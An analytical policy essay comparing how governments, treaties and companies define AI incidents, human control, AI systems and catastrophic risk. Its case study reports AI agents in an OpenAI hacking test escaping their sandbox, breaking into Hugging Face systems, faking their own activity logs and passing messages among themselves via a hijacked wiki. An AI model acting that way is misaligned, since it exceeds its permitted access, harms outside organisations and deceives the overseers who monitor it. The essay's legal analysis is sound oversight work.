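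China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term, replying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A few days later its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

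For now this dispute seems to be only about words, because both names refer to the same talks and American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. It could become substantive if the name entered a binding text, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Suppose an agreement required each side to report "super intelligence incidents", and an ordinary chatbot helped to cause a blackout. A government could decline to report the blackout on the grounds that the chatbot wasn't superintelligent.

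The White House had not specified which incidents would justify using the US-China AI incident channel, or what information each side would share, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report on the Greek technology site InfoCom. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, three American experts described possible triggers, and each divided "incident" into different categories.

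- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that the governments would need to agree on a threshold for notification.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

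If an agent broke into a health database and read some records without damaging anything, Triolo's trigger would apply and Chan's probably wouldn't. If a criminal deliberately used AI to shut down a hospital, the harm would meet Chan's threshold, but the event might not be the kind of accident he had in mind. Two governments that agreed to report "serious AI incidents" without defining the term could disagree about whether either case qualified.

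The Center for American Progress had recommended that the governments define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI, a phrase it took from a post by China's state broadcaster that distinguished such threats from mere technological competition. The Center wanted to start with a narrow definition and expand it later. This is sensible because a short list of serious cases gives each side less to exploit. But the Center acknowledged that anyone who doesn't want a definition will find a way to refuse one.

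In November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the two governments described human control of military AI differently too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's Xinhua news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

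A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. If an AI system proposes 100 targets and an officer has a minute to approve them all, the officer has 0.6 seconds for each. This meets Bessent's version, at least literally, but a Chinese or American official could still say that the targets weren't under human control. Bessent's wording also shifts in scope, first covering "any" military decision and then only "major" actions. Earlier that month he had used a third expression, "keeping human judgment firmly in command", in a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

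### Human control over weapons

Diplomats have argued about involvement, judgment and control for more than a decade in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. An autonomous weapon needn't use AI. Once somebody activates it, it can choose a target and attack without further approval, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

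Many campaigners want to ban weapons that people can't *meaningfully* control. The American glossary splits "meaningful human control" into three components, which it takes from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they do is lawful.
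3. Designers have tested the weapon and operators have proper training, so that control is effective.

The American government's own rule doesn't use the phrase, but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides when and where to launch a drone exercises judgment, even if nobody can direct the drone afterwards. The rule also doesn't specify how much judgment is "appropriate".

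The Chinese glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), describes meaningful human control as a concept from academic papers, "not an official military term". The Chinese experts understand it as human confirmation at critical points, such as during target verification and just before a strike.

They also include their government's list of five traits that make an autonomous weapon "unacceptable": it can kill, it works without any human intervention, nobody can stop it once it is active, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways people can't predict. A weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. Five yes-or-no traits allow 32 combinations, and a ban on weapons with all five covers only one of them, whereas a ban on weapons with any of the traits would cover 31. Both sides of a negotiation could therefore agree that these are the relevant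 traits and still disagree enormously about what to ban.

Two weapons show how much the wording of a definition matters. One is a ship-mounted gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. A trained crew switches it on during a battle and can switch it off. The other is a drone that searches a large area for ten hours and destroys whatever its sensors identify as a tank. Nobody can contact it after launch.

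| Wording | Ship's gun | Drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three components in the American glossary | Met, if the crew knows enough about what else is in the air | Doubtful, because the operator may not know enough about the targets |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably met | Depends on what is "appropriate" |
| Human confirmation, in the Chinese glossary | Not met, because nobody confirms each target | Not met |
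| "Unacceptable" by the five Chinese traits | No, because the crew can stop it | No, because it selects its targets and doesn't learn |

Under the Chinese glossary, both weapons lack meaningful human control, but neither is "unacceptable". A Chinese delegate could therefore agree with a campaigner that the drone lacks meaningful human control and still oppose a ban on it. The drone isn't "acceptable" either, since an acceptable weapon must allow people to intervene at any time. A reader who knew only that China wanted to ban "unacceptable" weapons might not realize that a weapon can fall into neither category.

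Government experts in the UN talks made some progress by splitting control into practical elements. Their 2023 report listed limits on the types of target and on how long, where and at what scale a weapon operates, as well as training for its operators. These are easier to check than "meaningful" control. For example, delegates could compare a drone that searches 10 square kilometres for one hour with one that searches 8,000 for ten hours, though they would still have to decide how large an area and how long a search to allow.

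By late 2026 the group had reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. The treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, took up that question. The countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The countries didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

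About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

This looks like a located disagreement, because countries agreed on the elements and then openly disagreed about their legal force, which no definition of control could settle. But countries may have accepted the elements more readily because nothing was binding, so some disagreement about control may still be hidden. Asking each delegation separately to judge cases like the ship's gun and the drone would help show how much they agree.

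The word "instrument" may have attracted support in the same way. An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so countries that want very different things can vote to negotiate one. In October, 163 countries backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to do so, many more than the 100 or so that wanted binding rules soon, though the two numbers come from bodies with different members and aren't directly comparable.

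## Definitions in laws and company rules

Many governments share a definition of *AI system*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted it in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The OECD explains that the old wording referred to objectives defined by people. This didn't suit chatbots well, because they acquire their objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly from human feedback. The new wording allows "explicit or implicit" objectives, and it adds "content" to the list of outputs so that it clearly covers systems that write text or make images.

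The OECD also hoped the revision would align its definition with laws then in preparation, including the EU's AI Act. The Act uses nearly the same words as the OECD's definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the Act's definition into seven elements. The Commission approved the guidelines in draft in February 2025 and issued the final version in July.

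| Element | Required? | Meaning in the guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-based | Yes | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers |
| Autonomy | Yes | Can produce an output that no person has exactly specified |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | No | May go on learning while people use it |
| Objectives | Yes, of either kind | Stated in the code, or implicit in behaviour or training data |
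| Inference | Yes | Works out how to produce outputs, using learning or encoded knowledge |
| Outputs | Yes, of any kind | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Influence on surroundings | Yes, of either kind | Can affect physical objects or digital spaces |

The guidelines explicitly call autonomy "necessary", inference "indispensable" and adaptiveness "facultative", meaning optional. The status of the other four follows from the wording.

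An optional element excludes nothing, which makes it easy to accept. Suppose one government thinks that a real AI system keeps learning in use, and another wants its law to cover chatbots that never change after release. Both can sign a text under which a system "may" adapt. This is only an inference from the wording, since the OECD's explanation doesn't describe such a bargain. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most heavily trained models, defines an AI model in similar terms to the OECD's but leaves out adaptiveness, and the omission doesn't change what the definition covers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition.

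The autonomy requirement is less flexible. The OECD's text says that AI systems vary in their autonomy, which someone could read as including systems with none. The EU's guidelines rule out that reading because a recital of the AI Act requires "some degree" of independence from people.

The OECD says that common definitions help governments work together "even with varying approaches" to managing AI. Its definition seems to achieve this modest aim, since California and the EU can mean roughly the same thing by AI and still impose quite different duties on the companies that make it.

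The seven elements don't settle every case. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula whose weights are learned from past customers' records. The formula produces decisions that nobody specified one by one, so it seems to have every required element. Yet the guidelines exclude some systems that can infer but don't go beyond "basic data processing", and they mention logistic regression in that passage. They suggest that long, established use is a sign that a system belongs in this group. The age of a method isn't among the seven elements, so a bank and a regulator who accepted all seven could still disagree about whether the definition covers the loan system.

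Chess programs raise a similar problem. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet exclude a traditional chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions. They also warn against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

### California's four kinds of incident

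In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it didn't intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran them in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents running on these models reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, while trying to solve the test, they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

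Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The incident makes a good test case because the parties largely agree on what happened and several laws might have applied. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" and requires developers to report any of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

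| Kind of incident | Harm or risk required | Does the break-in qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

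SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but the break-in falls outside that category under any definition because nobody was hurt.

The fourth category has three elements. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied them to the break-in soon after OpenAI's announcement.

- **Deception.** The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have done so, but public reports didn't say whether they had tried to hide anything. A month later, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes this element much easier to meet.
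- **Setting.** The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena consider this arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception or attacks on real companies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the opposite, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is hard to square with the text, which excludes only tests meant to produce the deceptive behaviour itself.
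- **Catastrophic risk.** The deception must demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy, because the damage was so far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But the law also lists the conduct through which a model might cause a catastrophe, and the list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The agents did both, so someone could fairly argue that only the scale was missing.

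A company must report only if all three elements are present. If a lawyer thinks each is 70% likely to be present, and they are independent, the chance that the company must report is 0.7³ ≈ 34%. If any one element were enough, the chance would be 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%. Arnold and Llerena recommend something closer to the second rule, in which deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but wouldn't be necessary. They point out that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone until they have the information a report would contain.

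Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The hearing took place two weeks before METR described the faked logs, and the office didn't discuss them in its later statement to Mission Local. It said only that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". That is partly true. The law requires an annual review of the three definitions that determine whom it covers: *frontier model*, *frontier developer* and *large frontier developer*. The review doesn't have to consider what counts as a critical safety incident.

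New York and Illinois define the term exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. Companies therefore have one definition to learn instead of three, but an event that isn't covered in California probably won't be covered in the other two states either.

### Opposite readings of the EU's rules

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

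The break-in looks like a cybersecurity breach. On a literal reading of the Code's definition, it is also a loss of control, since OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents. Companies have to assess the risk of loss of control, but neither of these deadlines depends on it. A model could therefore escape its developer's direction without triggering either deadline if it did no measurable harm.

Lawyers have mostly argued about a different element, whether the model was on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release and the duty applies to models already released. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, though future ones may not be.

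Two models took part, which favours Herbosch's reading. The unreleased one did most of the work, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, and an exemption for unreleased models doesn't obviously cover it. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the agents might have done the same damage, and Küsters's reading would be much stronger. It would be odd for a duty to report an attack to depend on whether one of the models involved was already public.

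The Commission may take a third view. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a Commission official's statement that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Whether the Act applies would then depend on the consequences rather than the release date. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into other organisations' systems. The investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers still contested the Act's reach.

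OpenAI's own reports don't show a clear rule either. In an earlier incident, thousands of the company's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI called this misalignment and filed a report with the Commission, although nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm. But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two incidents differently, but an outsider can't work them out from the term "serious incident".

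How people apply a law can show whether its definition leads different parties to the same verdict. Küsters and Herbosch considered the same duty and the same event but reached different verdicts. Their disagreement can at least be traced to a specific question, because both discuss which models and tests the law covers, and a court could settle that.

We can't observe what would have happened in July 2026 without the definition, under a broader California law or no law at all. OpenAI disclosed the break-in even though California's officials didn't think SB 53 required a report. The company may have wanted other companies to learn from the incident, as it says, or it may have disclosed the break-in because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police.

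### Facts, words and responsibility

Only a few facts were in dispute. Early reports differed on how many models took part. Many accounts, including OpenAI's, say the agents were looking for solutions to the test on Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Their aim matters for predicting what such agents will do next, but it doesn't affect whose systems they entered.

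The parties differed much more in the words they chose.

| Who | Description | Aspect of the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | An "unintended" byproduct of solving a test | What the developer and the models were trying to do |
| Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face | "No malicious intent" by OpenAI | What the company wanted |
| California's emergency office | An incident below the threshold | The amount of harm |
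| Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group | One of several "loss-of-control incidents" | The lack of human direction |

These descriptions are compatible, since an event can be unintended, free of malice, below a legal threshold and a loss of control all at once. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue, and Mission Local quotes Calvin. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also spoke of several recent cases of AI systems getting out of control, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). He was discussing the German wiki, and using the phrase in an interview doesn't commit the Commission to a legal classification.

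Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same things to Hugging Face, people would probably call it a dangerous act of cyber-espionage. The stolen credentials and the victim would be the same, so the label depends on who acted and why.

The definitions compared earlier give different answers to whether humans lost control of the agents. What happened wouldn't count as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It would count under the U.S. Senate bill, because the agents operated beyond their intended scope. These definitions don't clearly distinguish being unable to stop a system from failing to notice that it needs stopping.

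OpenAI's report suggests that this distinction mattered. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were passing messages to each other, and the people on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. In early July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses the agents had been using, and it resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point, so on one reading its staff had control throughout and didn't use it.

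The parties disagree about responsibility. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more harshly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Calvin accuses OpenAI of carrying on as usual despite warning signs, and says that the independent investigation barely discussed the company's "organizational failures". At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how effectively it responded. Their investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

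No definition of loss of control could fill that gap. Even if Calvin and OpenAI agreed on what to call the event, they would still need to know who saw the alerts and what those people did. The EU's rules at least separate what an event is called from who did what. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident, so it has less reason to dispute whether the label applies.

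### How companies define catastrophe and when to pause

OpenAI works with more than one definition of catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the company's practices under laws such as the AI Act, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in property damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each definition may suit its purpose, but if a model might cause a $20 billion blackout, the claim "this model poses no catastrophic risk" could be false under SB 53 and true under the Preparedness Framework.

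SB 53 is also more exact about marginal risk. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't argue that its chatbot adds little compared with a rival's.

Companies can change their own rules more easily than governments can change laws. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found in its latest AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain red lines. Anthropic changed its promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked both adequate safeguards and a significant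 lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

The new condition concerns Anthropic's lead over its competitors rather than the model itself. Suppose Anthropic pauses because its model has inadequate safeguards and it is a year ahead of everyone else. If a rival catches up, the reason to pause disappears, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

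There is a reasonable argument for this. If a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous, one company's pause may prevent little harm and may leave development to people who take fewer precautions. But if three companies with inadequate safeguards are within a month of each other and all follow the same rule, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, and the rule fails when the race is closest. Anthropic would also have to judge its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

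Anthropic and its critics could agree on what "adequate safeguards" means, and even on whether a particular model has them, but still disagree about this condition. Part of their dispute is factual, about how competitors would respond to a pause. The rest is about whether a company should keep a promise of restraint when its rivals have made none.
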